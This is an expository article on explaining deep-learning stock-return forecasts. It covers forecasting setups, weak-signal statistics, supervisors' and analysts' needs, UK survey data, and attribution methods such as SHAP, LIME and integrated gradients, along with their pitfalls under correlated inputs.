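# Explaining deep-learning market forecasts: analyst trust, accountability and supervisory expectations

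## What a deep-learning market forecast is and why people ask for its reasons

A deep-learning market forecast is an estimate of a future return, price or volatility (the size of price swings) that a deep neural network computes from market data. A neural network is a statistical model that passes its inputs through layers of simple arithmetic, and "deep" means that it has several such layers between the inputs and the answer. Investment firms use these forecasts to pick securities, size positions and measure risk. The network outputs a number without a reason, but analysts, clients, managers and regulators often want one. It is hard to produce a reason that is both readable and true to the network's calculation.

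Forecasting models for shares usually predict returns rather than prices. *Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit* (2026) gives the standard reasons. Prices drift over the years, while the average and variability of returns stay roughly stable. Returns also put a ten-dollar share and a thousand-dollar share on the same scale, and a fund needs them to decide how much of each to hold.

### From inputs to a position

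In *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing*, Peng and Wang (2026) follow the usual academic procedure to forecast US share returns one month ahead. A forecast made on 30 September 2023, for example, would use 161 numbers for each of roughly 5,000 companies. Of these, 153 describe the company, such as its size, past returns and accruals (the part of its earnings not yet backed by cash). The other eight describe the market and the economy, such as the Treasury-bill rate, and are the same for every company. Peng and Wang replace each company characteristic with the company's rank that month, so that a few extreme values don't dominate, and fill gaps with the median.

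News text needs an extra step, in which a language model turns an article or a company filing into structured data, such as a score for how favourable the news is. The forecasting model then uses this data alongside its other inputs. Peng and Wang describe other people's work that uses this method, but their own model starts from data that are already numerical.

The network combines the 161 numbers into a single prediction, the company's return for October 2023 minus the Treasury-bill rate. During training, an algorithm adjusts the constants in the network's arithmetic, called weights, to shrink the squared gap between predicted and actual returns over several decades of data. Peng and Wang repeat the training every year with the newest year of data added. They also run it ten times from different random starting points and average the ten forecasts, so that the result doesn't depend on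 a single starting point.

They then sort all the shares into ten groups by predicted return, buy the top group and sell the bottom group short, which means selling borrowed shares to profit if the price falls. Larger companies get larger weights in the portfolio. They repeat the process each month with new forecasts.

Whether the fund holds a share depends on how its forecast ranks among thousands of others, so a share can drop out of the top group while its own forecast stays the same. Explaining why the network predicted 1.2% for a company therefore does not fully explain why the fund owns it. A commercial firm may add further steps, such as an optimiser that trades return against risk, and each step makes the position depend less directly on the forecast.

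### Why nobody can read the network like a regression

A linear regression on the same inputs would have the form

r̂ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₆₁x₁₆₁

where r̂ is the predicted return and the x's are the inputs. Each coefficient means something on its own. Raise x₁ by one unit, leave the rest alone, and the forecast moves by b₁, for every company and in every month. (With 161 overlapping inputs even this reading needs some care, because two inputs that carry similar information can trade coefficients from one sample to the next.)

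A neural network instead computes

h₁ = φ(W₁x + c₁), h₂ = φ(W₂h₁ + c₂), and so on, up to r̂ = w·h + c

Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes each sum through a nonlinear function φ, which typically leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero or near it. Without this nonlinearity, the layers would reduce to an ordinary linear regression.

In a toy model with a single bend, the forecast is max(0, momentum + value − 1), where momentum scores a share's recent performance and value scores how cheap it is, each from 0 to 1. If a company scores 0.3 on momentum and 0.4 on value, a small rise in momentum doesn't change the forecast. If it scores 0.7 and 0.6, the forecast rises by the same amount as momentum. The effect of momentum therefore depends on the company and the moment.

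One of the smaller designs that Peng and Wang test has three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. Each network has 5,857 weights, compared with 162 coefficients for the regression, and the final forecast averages ten such networks. Anyone who has the file can look up every weight, but beyond the first layer no weight applies to momentum or accruals alone, because every unit there receives mixtures of the inputs.

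### How weak the signal is

Researchers usually measure accuracy by out-of-sample R², the proportion of the variation in returns that the forecasts account for in months outside the training data. In the version common in this literature, a perfect forecast scores 100% and a forecast of zero return for every stock scores 0%. The reference point is *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), by Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu. Their best neural network had three hidden layers and reached an R² of about 0.40% for the monthly returns of individual US stocks, and adding layers did not help.

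The figures have changed little since. Peng and Wang report averages between 0.09% and 0.33%, depending on the network's design and depth. These averages are not directly comparable with the 2020 figure, because Peng and Wang drop the most extreme 5% of each month's forecasts and rescale the rest by a factor they fit to the realised returns, and this rescaling can only raise the score.

If a share's monthly returns typically vary by 10 percentage points around their average, well-calibrated forecasts with an R² of 0.4% would vary by √0.004 × 10, or about 0.6 of a percentage point. They would miss nearly all of the variation in the share's returns. Daily data are also noisy, and *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (2026) describes their signal-to-noise ratio as "exceptionally low".

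A signal this weak can still make money for a fund that applies it to hundreds of shares, because the errors partly cancel. Researchers usually measure performance with the Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that return. For a portfolio that is long some shares and short others, they use the difference in return between the two sides instead. Peng and Wang's portfolios have average Sharpe ratios from 0.82 to 2.07.

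Much of that range comes from a single choice of architecture. Among networks with 11 to 20 hidden layers, Peng and Wang's tailored design scores 0.89 in its plain form and 2.07 with shortcuts that carry an earlier layer's output forward, so that later layers only correct it. Some of the plain benchmark networks collapsed in training and gave every share the same forecast. The portfolios also trade heavily, turning over more than 200% a month. Peng and Wang find that the advantage of the shortcuts remains after trading costs, but it is harder to say how much of the return a real fund would have kept.

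### Why results alone take so long

Suppose an investor wants to tell from returns alone whether a strategy has skill. If it earns μ a year on average with volatility σ, then after T years the standard error of that average is σ/√T. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic:

t = μ / (σ/√T) = Sharpe ratio × √T

Statisticians conventionally want a t-statistic of about 2 before they treat a result as more than luck. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which would be respectable for a real fund, takes 16 years to reach that level, because 0.5 × √16 = 2.

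Even 16 years is optimistic. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has an expected t of 2 after 16 years, so it has only a roughly even chance of reaching 2 by then. An investor who requires a t of 3, to allow for the strategies that someone tried and dropped, has to wait 36 years. The formula also assumes that skill stays constant throughout.

A Sharpe ratio of 2.07 would need less than one year, but that ratio comes from a backtest, a simulation on historical data that researchers have combed through for decades. Peng and Wang take sensible precautions, such as fixing their grid of designs in advance and reporting averages over it, but the general hazard remains. *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* reports a consensus that predictability comes and goes with market conditions and that searching over specifications easily overstates it. A new strategy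 also has no live record at the start, and if a firm retrains its model every year, a 16-year record will cover 16 different networks.

One reason people ask for the reasons behind a forecast is to catch errors. An analyst who learns that a forecast rests on a mistyped share count can reject it right away. I would not claim that explanations do more than this, since people can find a plausible story for a lucky strategy about as easily as for a skilled one.

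### Who asks, and what for

An analyst reviewing a single forecast wants to know whether it is plausible. This means checking whether the inputs are right and whether the network is relying on information that has just become outdated, such as the trading history of a company that received a takeover bid an hour ago. Analysts who turn the forecast into a recommendation may also have a professional duty to show a reasonable basis for it.

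A validator checks whether a model is sound and performs as expected. Validators care less about any single forecast than about which inputs generally drive the model, whether that makes economic sense, and when the model fails. Clients and accountable managers tend to ask for reasons later, often after a loss, and they want to know whether the firm can defend what it did.

Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed twenty finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025. The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions, and saw a system without them as a liability however transparent it was. They said ease of understanding affected whether staff trusted a tool, used it and could defend it. The study covers finance broadly, including lending, so it is only indirect evidence about market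 forecasts. It fits with earlier research, cited by Evite and colleagues, which found that such users need an explanation they can put in a file note or use to answer a regulator, and rarely need to know how the network works.

Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks, investment firms or markets, want to know whether a firm has its model under control. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) write that a supervisor is unlikely to trust a model whose results nobody can understand. They link poor explainability to model risk, the possibility of financial harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model.

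Supervisors also want to know whether many firms depend on the same data, model or supplier, so that they might all sell at once. No single firm can answer this, and explanations from individual firms would help only if someone compared them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee took up a version of this question in November 2026, when it considered what could happen if many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) respond to similar information. The Bank warned that increasingly autonomous systems could amplify volatility and strains on liquidity.

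### Explainability, interpretability and kinds of explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that explainability has no agreed definition. They define it as the extent to which "a model's output can be explained to a human". Following IBM, they distinguish it from interpretability, which concerns the model's inner workings. Explainability is therefore about why the model gave a particular forecast, while interpretability is about how the model produced it. A large network can be at least partly explainable in this sense and still be uninterpretable.

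The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) more or less reverses the two meanings. In its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), explainability concerns a system's mechanisms (the "how") and interpretability concerns the meaning of its output (the "why"). Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, also ties explainability to a model's workings, and to how far people can understand them in non-technical terms. "Explainability" may therefore mean different things in two documents that both require it.

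Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all shares and months, for instance by ranking the inputs by importance. A local explanation covers one forecast, often through an attribution, which divides that forecast among the inputs. Shapley values are the best-known way to compute attributions. Global and local explanations can differ without either being wrong, because an input such as the Treasury-bill rate might matter little on average but dominate the forecast for one heavily indebted company.

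A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after training to a model that people cannot read directly. Because the method is separate from the model, its explanation can be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which the explanation matches what the model computes. People can read an inherently interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a regression with few inputs, without a post hoc explanation. Some neural networks are partly interpretable. For example, the model in *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (2025) has a "consensus bottleneck" that ties its return forecasts to approximations of analysts' consensus variables, which people in finance already know how to read.

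People disagree about how much accuracy an interpretable model loses. Evite and colleagues point to work in finance where the loss was small. Even so, *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Mohsin and Nasim, 2025) reports that post hoc methods dominate the research. The review narrowed 6,086 search results to 30 influential studies, keeping only papers with at least 50 citations. That threshold favours older work, so newer interpretable designs may be more common than the review suggests.

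### How many firms use AI, and how well they understand it

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey UK financial firms about AI every two years or so. Their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and that 86% of them use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though changes in the respondents and in the survey's scope limit the comparison. Among the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to be using agents for sensitive tasks, such as executing trades, within the coming year.

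The earlier survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), measured understanding more directly. It had 118 respondents. Among firms using or planning to use AI, 46% said they understood it only partially and 34% said they understood it completely. Yet 81% of the firms already using AI applied some explainability method, most often feature importance (72%), which is a global ranking of inputs, or Shapley values (64%). Many firms must therefore have used these methods without fully understanding their AI.

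Firms attribute their partial understanding largely to third-party models, which they increasingly depend on. Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material in 2026, up from 35% two years earlier, and 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a constraint on using them. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese-language article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party systems, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. It also names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater as firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself.

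Firms reported all these numbers themselves, and the numbers cover uses ranging from coding assistants to fraud detection. Gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, was the most common type of model in 2024, at 32% of reported uses. The published figures do not show how many firms trade on forecasts from deep neural networks.

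## How a forecast is divided among its inputs

In a linear regression, an input's share of a forecast is its coefficient times the difference between the input and a reference value. In a neural network, two inputs may together produce an effect that neither produces alone, and attribution methods use different rules to split that joint effect between them.

### The Shapley formula

Lloyd Shapley worked out the best-known rule in the early 1950s for a problem in game theory, the fair division of a joint profit among the people who earned it. In forecasting, the inputs take the place of the people and the forecast takes the place of the profit. Input i receives

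φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i.

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the forecast when the inputs in S take their actual values and all the others stay at a baseline. The second bracket is what input i adds to the forecast once the inputs in S take their actual values. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that the inputs in S, and no others, come before i when the inputs are revealed one at a time in random order. The Shapley value is therefore an input's average effect over all possible orders.

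The weights are not all equal. In *Model Fingerprint*, Li, Li and Turkington (2026) give the example of a house-price forecast based on location, floor area and age. Learning that the house is downtown adds $50,000 when nothing else is known, $80,000 when only the area is known, $60,000 when only the age is known and $90,000 when both are known. Of the possible orders in which the three inputs can be learned, location comes first in a third, second after area in a sixth, second after age in a sixth and last in a third. Weighting the four amounts by these fractions gives location a share of $70,000.

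Shapley's rule is the only one with four properties:

- The shares add up to the forecast minus the baseline forecast.
- Two inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares.
- An input that never changes the forecast gets nothing.
- When two models are added together, their shares add too.

The last property is useful for forecasts like those of Peng and Wang, which average ten networks, because each input's share of the average forecast is the average of its shares across the ten networks. But the rule is unique only after someone has chosen v, which includes choosing the baseline.

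### A forecast with two inputs

Suppose a model forecasts next month's return, in per cent, as

forecast = 0.2 + 0.5M + 0.3V + 0.4MV

where M is 1 for a share with high momentum and V is 1 for a share with low volatility; otherwise they are 0. A share with both has a forecast of 1.4.

The baseline is a stock with neither momentum nor low volatility, which has a forecast of 0.2. A stock with both has a forecast of 1.4, which leaves 1.2 to divide between the two inputs. If momentum is added first, it raises the forecast from 0.2 to 0.7, a gain of 0.5. If it is added second, it raises the forecast from 0.5 to 1.4, a gain of 0.9. Its contribution is the average of the two gains, 0.7. Low volatility adds 0.3 when it comes first and 0.7 when it comes second, so its contribution is 0.5.

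The rule splits the joint effect of 0.4 equally: momentum gets 0.5 + 0.2 and low volatility gets 0.3 + 0.2. Li and colleagues prove that the rule always divides a joint effect equally among the inputs involved, so three inputs would each get a third. An analyst can't tell from the shares alone that a joint effect exists. If told that low volatility contributed 0.5, the analyst might expect the forecast to fall by 0.5 if the stock became volatile, but it would fall by 0.7.

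Other baselines give other answers for the same share and the same model:

| Baseline | Baseline forecast | Share of momentum | Share of low volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (0,0) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| High momentum only (1,0) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Low volatility only (0,1) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average over all four kinds of share, equally common | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Every row is arithmetically correct. Against the baseline (1,0), momentum gets an attribution of zero because the baseline share also has high momentum. This comparison suits an analyst choosing among high-momentum shares, but a client who asks why the fund holds this share rather than a typical one needs the last row. The choice of baseline can make an input look decisive or irrelevant, so an attribution means little unless the baseline is stated.

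### From the formula to SHAP

A network with 161 inputs needs all 161 numbers to produce a forecast, so v(S) has no obvious value when S contains only twelve of them. Training a separate network for every set of inputs would solve this but is almost never feasible. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017), keeps the trained network, repeatedly fills in the missing inputs with values from other observations, and averages the resulting forecasts. The usual baseline is therefore the model's average forecast. The fill-in values can respect or ignore the relationships between inputs, and this choice matters when inputs are correlated.

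The number of sets is also a difficulty. Each input is either in a set or out of it, so n inputs form 2ⁿ sets, and every extra input doubles the work. Ten inputs form 1,024 sets, twenty form about a million, and 161 form roughly 3 × 10⁴⁸, which is more than any computer could evaluate.

SHAP programs therefore take shortcuts. The simplest is to draw a few thousand random orders, reveal the inputs one by one in each, and average the change in the forecast when each input is revealed. Kernel SHAP instead draws random sets of inputs and fits a weighted linear regression to the resulting forecasts, with the most weight on sets that are nearly empty or nearly full. The regression coefficients estimate the Shapley values. Deep SHAP, made for neural networks, passes contributions backwards through the layers. Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values quickly. Analysts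 can also group the inputs into families, such as momentum or valuation, because eight families have only 256 possible sets.

Li and colleagues, who work at the research arm of the bank State Street, propose computing only the effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs, and grouping the rest together. For 161 inputs, that means 161 single effects and 12,880 pair effects. In their test on Californian house prices, which used eight inputs, these effects accounted for about 97% of the prediction. The drawback is that an irrelevant input can receive a small share of the remainder. House prices are far more predictable than returns, so the 97% may not hold for markets.

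The analyst usually sees a SHAP explanation as a bar chart. The chart starts at the average forecast, and each bar shows how much one input raises or lowers the total, ending at the forecast for the share in question. CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, describes managers who produce such charts when a client asks why they took a position. These charts are at least about a particular forecast, whereas other managers describe only their research process, which explains how they make decisions in general and not why they took that position.

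### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) replaces the network with a simple model that is roughly right near one forecast. It takes the inputs for one share and a trained model that it can query as often as needed. The program then creates many altered copies of the share, asks the model for a forecast for each, and fits a short linear regression to the answers, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. As Demirbaga and Xu (2024) set out in *Empirical Asset Pricing Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, it chooses the simple model g that minimises

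Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x,z)² / σ²)

f is the original model, x is the share, z is an altered copy of x, and D is the distance between x and z. Ω is a penalty that keeps g short, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

In the two-input example, suppose the original share has a weight of 1, copies with one input changed have a weight of 1/4, and the copy with both changed has a weight of 1/16. Without a penalty, the best-fitting regression gives momentum a coefficient of 0.82 and low volatility 0.62. With equal weights, the coefficients would be 0.70 and 0.50. The explanation therefore depends on σ, a setting unrelated to the market or the forecasting model. Unlike Shapley values, the coefficients need not add up to the forecast minus a baseline.

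The analyst sees a list of conditions, each with a bar beside it. Demirbaga and Xu show one such list for a gradient-boosting model's forecast for Colgate-Palmolive in December 2022. The condition that raised the forecast most, with a bar of 0.17, was six-month momentum of −0.12 or less, which Colgate met at −0.19. Weak momentum normally points to lower returns, and Demirbaga and Xu suggest that the model had learned a rebound effect.

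### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how much the forecast changes for a tiny change in one input. On its own it can mislead, because a network may be flat at exactly the point where the share sits. Integrated gradients, which Valensky and Mohaghegh describe in *Evaluating Transparency*, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual inputs. On a straight path, the share of input i is

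IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where x is the actual input vector, x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the share. In practice the program averages the gradients at perhaps fifty points. Because each pass through the network yields the gradients for all inputs at once, the method is cheap even with hundreds of them.

In the toy network from earlier, max(0, momentum + value − 1), a company that scores 0.7 on momentum and 0.6 on value gets a forecast of 0.3. Starting from a baseline of zero on both scores, the forecast stays at zero for the first 77% of the path and rises over the last 23%. Momentum therefore gets 0.7 × 0.23, or 0.16, and value gets 0.6 × 0.23, or 0.14. Shapley's rule gives each of them 0.15, because neither score lifts the forecast above zero by itself. Both divisions add up to 0.3, and the network provides no basis for choosing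 between them.

Integrated gradients produces output that looks like a SHAP chart, with one signed bar per input. But the method needs a model with usable gradients, which rules out decision trees. It also handles yes-or-no inputs poorly. If an input records whether a company has just started paying dividends, the path from the baseline to the actual value passes through companies that have "half started", a case that never appears in the network's training data.

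### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is a global method that needs a trained model and data with known outcomes. Valensky and Mohaghegh first measure the model's average squared error on the test data. They then shuffle one input's column, so that each row gets another row's value, and measure the error again. The increase in error is that input's importance. The analyst sees the inputs ranked by importance, often with the scores scaled to add up to 100%.

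Permutation importance measures how much an input helps accuracy, whereas the average size of an input's Shapley values measures how much it moves the forecasts. An input that moves the forecasts without making them more accurate will score high by Shapley values and near zero by permutation. Return forecasting models explain so little that shuffling an input may change their accuracy only slightly, so it makes sense to repeat the shuffling many times.

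Valensky and Mohaghegh compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance on three models of the S&P 500 index. They used daily opening, high, low, closing and adjusted closing prices, along with trading volume, from April 1982 to August 2023. According to SHAP and LIME, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence day by day, relied mostly on the latest day. A convolutional network, which scans the sequence with small filters, used the two days before the latest day but did not use the latest day itself. Volume had very little effect on any model's forecasts.

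For the decision tree, SHAP and LIME both ranked the closing price first, but permutation importance assigned 89% of the total importance to the adjusted closing price. These two columns are normally identical for a share index, so an analyst can learn nothing about the market from the disagreement. It is a mild example of how methods can divide importance differently when inputs overlap.

### Counterfactual explanations

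A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. It needs the share's inputs, the model and a threshold, and a search program looks for the closest alternative x′ to the actual inputs x:

minimise D(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < c

where c is the forecast below which the fund would not buy.

In the two-input example, suppose the fund buys any share with a forecast above 0.6. The fund would still buy the share without low volatility, because the forecast would be 0.7, but not without high momentum, because the forecast would fall to 0.5. The analyst therefore reads that the fund would not have bought this share if its momentum had been low. If the threshold were 1.0, losing either feature would be enough to prevent the purchase, and there would be two equally short explanations.

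Many people find such a sentence easier to use than a bar chart. For a fund that buys the top tenth of shares, though, the threshold depends on every other forecast that month. The search also needs limits, or it may suggest an impossible company, such as one whose twelve-month return contradicts its monthly returns.

When the input is text, researchers can test a forecast by changing words. *Enhancing Profitability and Investor Confidence through Interpretable AI Models for Investment Decisions* (Arshad, Latif and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 study by Yang and colleagues on news about mergers and acquisitions. Yang and colleagues trained a language-processing network on more than 4,000 cases from a database of real deals. They then altered words in each article, keeping it grammatical, until the prediction flipped. Financial experts scored the results 0.85 for plausibility. Arshad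 and colleagues object that the study did not cover cancelled or pending deals, and that an article's tone may be a poor guide to whether a deal goes through.

### What researchers have found in market models

The most cited evidence on what drives return forecasts uses a simpler measure than any of these. It comes from *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018), the working-paper version of the study behind the 0.40% reference point. Gu, Kelly and Xiu set one input to zero for every share and month, without retraining the model, and recorded how far R² fell. They had already converted each company characteristic to a rank between −1 and 1, where zero is the median company, so this measure also has a baseline.

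The data covered nearly 30,000 US shares from 1957 to 2016. The inputs were 94 company characteristics, eight economic variables and 74 industry indicators. Multiplying the characteristics by the economic variables brought the total to 920. The most influential characteristics were very similar across the models. Recent price trends ranked first, including last month's return and momentum over the past year, followed by measures of how easily a share trades and how risky it is. Valuation and other accounting measures ranked lower.

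Gu and colleagues ran two sensible checks on this ranking. They compared it with a second measure, which for the neural networks adds up squared gradients, and the two agreed well, with correlations of 84% to 98% across models. They also added five made-up characteristics with no connection to returns, and these ranked near the bottom. However, they measured importance on the training data, so the ranking shows which inputs helped the models fit the past, not necessarily which ones helped them forecast.

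The relative importance of economic variables varied much more from model to model. The default spread, the extra yield on riskier corporate bonds, accounted for 42% of the importance of economic variables in a penalised linear regression and less than 0.1% in the three-layer neural network. Importance is a property of a model, so it is risky to treat it as a fact about what moves markets. Gu and colleagues make the related point that better forecasts do not on their own reveal economic mechanisms.

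They also varied two inputs at once in the three-layer network to look for joint effects. Shares that did badly last month tend to recover, and those that did well tend to fall back. In the network, this reversal was strongest among small companies, where it was nearly linear. Among large companies, it appeared mainly after a share had done well. A single importance score for last month's return would not show this difference between small and large companies.

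*Beyond the Black Box* (Li, Turkington and Yazdani, 2020) introduces the "model fingerprint", which separates the effects of a model's inputs into linear, non-linear and interaction effects. To measure one input's effect, the method fixes the input at a value, combines that value with every actual row of the other inputs, and averages the forecasts. Repeating this for many values produces a curve. The best straight line through the curve gives the linear effect, and the curve's distance from the line gives the non-linear effect. To measure the interaction between two inputs, the method varies both together and subtracts their individual effects. All these effects are in units of predicted return, so an analyst can compare them across models.

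They tested the method on one-month returns for every pair among ten major currencies, using five inputs and data from January 1990 to March 2019. The models were a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a gradient-boosting model and a neural network. In all three, the linear effects had almost the same relative sizes, and the largest interaction was between the gap in interest rates and a measure of market turbulence. The models favoured currencies with high interest rates in calm markets, a well-known strategy called the carry trade, and did the opposite in turbulent markets.

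An experienced currency trader would recognise that pattern, which makes it more convincing as an explanation, but it added little to performance on new data. On the training data, which ran to 2015, the neural network's portfolio had a return-to-risk ratio of 1.08, against 0.70 for a linear regression. From 2016 to March 2019, the ratios were 0.95 and 0.94. The fingerprint described the interaction faithfully, but the test period did not confirm its value, though 39 months is too short to show that the interaction is worthless.

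Demirbaga and Xu's study is larger and much harder to trust. They applied SHAP and LIME to four models of monthly US share returns, using 209 company characteristics from 1957 to 2022. In XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, the most important inputs were the highest recent return, closeness to the 52-week high and twelve-month momentum. These three outweighed 200 other inputs combined. The neural network relied more on company fundamentals, such as firm age.

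The accuracy reported in the 2024 study is suspiciously high. XGBoost reached an out-of-sample R² of 76%, about 190 times the best figure in Gu and colleagues' study. Demirbaga and Xu's earlier *Machine Learning Execution Time in Asset Pricing* (2023) reports 78%. A model that could account for three quarters of the variation in monthly returns would be extremely profitable, yet the Sharpe ratio in the 2024 study was at most 1.67. Gu and colleagues' network reached 2.45 on a similar equally weighted portfolio with an R² of 0.40%. The most likely cause of the high R² is that information about the future leaked into the training data or the inputs. If so, the SHAP charts may accurately describe a model that could not work in practice.

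Their neural network failed in the other direction, with a negative R². Its average forecast was 1.159, a return of 116% a month if it is on the same scale as the XGBoost forecasts. An attribution method divides any forecast among its inputs, even an implausible one, so SHAP still produced an orderly chart in which firm age raised Colgate's forecast and a revenue surprise lowered it.

Demirbaga and Xu also used the explanations to improve the models, by focusing the tuning on the 20 inputs with the highest SHAP values. R² rose for all four models, including from 0.796 to 0.815 for XGBoost. The doubts about the underlying figures make this weak evidence that explanations improve forecasts.

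A more promising use of attribution is to learn from a network and then replace it with a model that analysts can read directly. *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) starts with a network that forecasts the next return and the next signed volume (trading volume, positive for purchases and negative for sales). Shapley values separate the influence of past returns from that of past signed volume. The study then builds a model with an explicit formula to reproduce the patterns. Analysts can test this formula on new data without relying on the attribution that suggested it.

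### Models built to be readable

A model with such a formula is inherently interpretable. A regression with three inputs is the simplest case. An additive model is more flexible:

r̂ = b₀ + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₙ(xₙ)

Each s is a curve that an analyst can plot and inspect. The forecast is easy to divide because each input's share is the height of its curve relative to the baseline. But an additive model doesn't let one input change the effect of another, so it could not represent the 0.4MV term in the earlier example.

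Gu and colleagues tested models of both kinds against less readable ones on the same US shares:

| Model | R², monthly returns | R², annual returns |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on size, value and momentum | 0.16% | 2.50% |
| Penalised linear regression (elastic net) | 0.11% | 1.78% |
| Additive model with curves | 0.19% | 2.60% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.34% | 3.09% |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.40% | 3.40% |

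For monthly returns, the readable models' R² is less than half of the network's, which is already small. The gap is proportionally smaller for annual returns, where the additive model's R² is about a quarter below the network's. The monthly long-short portfolio, with larger weights for larger companies, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 using the network and 0.61 using the three-input regression.

The additive model allows curves but does little better than the straight lines of the three-input regression, so Gu and colleagues conclude that the network's advantage comes largely from interactions between inputs. Their simulations support this conclusion. The simple models did best on artificial returns generated by a purely linear and additive process, while trees and networks did best when the process included interactions. An additive model with a few well-chosen pairs of inputs might recover some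 of the lost accuracy and stay readable, but they did not test one.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. The network beats both the three-input regression and the additive model at the usual 5% significance level, but beats neither at the stricter level that Gu and colleagues use to allow for twelve comparisons. In the currency study, where the linear model had only five carefully chosen inputs, using a readable model barely reduced performance on new data.

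Small decision trees are also readable, since each forecast follows from a few yes-or-no questions, but there is less evidence about them. The tree models in Gu and colleagues' study combine many trees, and nobody can read hundreds of trees at once, even if each is short. Demirbaga and Xu tested a single tree, and its Sharpe ratio of 1.64 was close to XGBoost's 1.67, but the implausible accuracy of their models makes the comparison hard to use.

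A constrained network, such as the consensus-bottleneck model in *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns*, is a compromise between readability and accuracy, though the constraint's effect on accuracy depends on the forecast horizon. For short-horizon forecasts, making the network readable used some of the limited capacity it needed for accuracy. For annual forecasts, the constraint appeared to improve accuracy, probably because it kept the network from fitting noise. This result comes from only one design, but it fits the general rule that restrictions help when data are scarce and noisy. The network is still only partly readable, because an analyst can inspect the approximated consensus figures but needs an attribution to learn how the network produced them.

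## Where such explanations mislead on market data

Many inputs to a market forecast carry nearly the same information. Momentum over eleven months is close to momentum over twelve, and two suppliers' figures for a company's earnings growth usually agree. A network can be equally accurate whether it uses one of two such inputs, the other, or both, but its attributions will differ depending on which it uses.

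### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two suppliers' measures of earnings growth, scaled so that the average company scores 0, and that they are equal for every company throughout the training data. Three networks could use them in these ways, with the average company as the baseline:

| What the network computes | Forecast when both inputs are +1 | Attribution to x₁ and x₂ | Forecast when x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1 |
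|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | +1 | 100% and 0% | +1 |
| x₂ | +1 | 0% and 100% | −1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | +1 | 50% and 50% | 0 |

As long as the inputs agree, nobody can tell the networks apart by their forecasts, however many years of data they test. But if one supplier changes how it treats a merger, the two figures for a company no longer match, and the company's forecast may be good, bad or average depending on the network.

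Each attribution accurately described its own network. An analyst who saw 100% on x₁ could have concluded that any error in that supplier's figures would pass straight into the forecast, which no accuracy test would have revealed. But the analyst would have been wrong to conclude that x₁ matters for returns and x₂ does not, because the two cannot be told apart in the training data.

Retraining can reverse the attribution. In the simplest network, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, each training step changes both weights by the same amount because the two inputs are identical. Training therefore brings the sum of the weights to the right value, here 1, but leaves their difference at its random starting value. If the weights start at 0.6 and −0.1, they end at 0.85 and 0.15. If they start at −0.2 and 0.3, they end at 0.25 and 0.75. A firm that retrains every year might tell a client that x₁ accounted for 85% of a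 forecast and, a year later, 25% of an identical one. If the inputs diverged during the year, the new data may be evidence of which one to trust, and the reversal is then informative.

Averaging several networks, as Peng and Wang do, tends to make the split between similar inputs more equal, and so does penalising large weights. Both also make the forecast less extreme when the inputs diverge. Another remedy is to report similar inputs as one group, which would get 100% in all three networks. That figure is stable, but the analyst can no longer see from it which supplier's error would distort the forecast.

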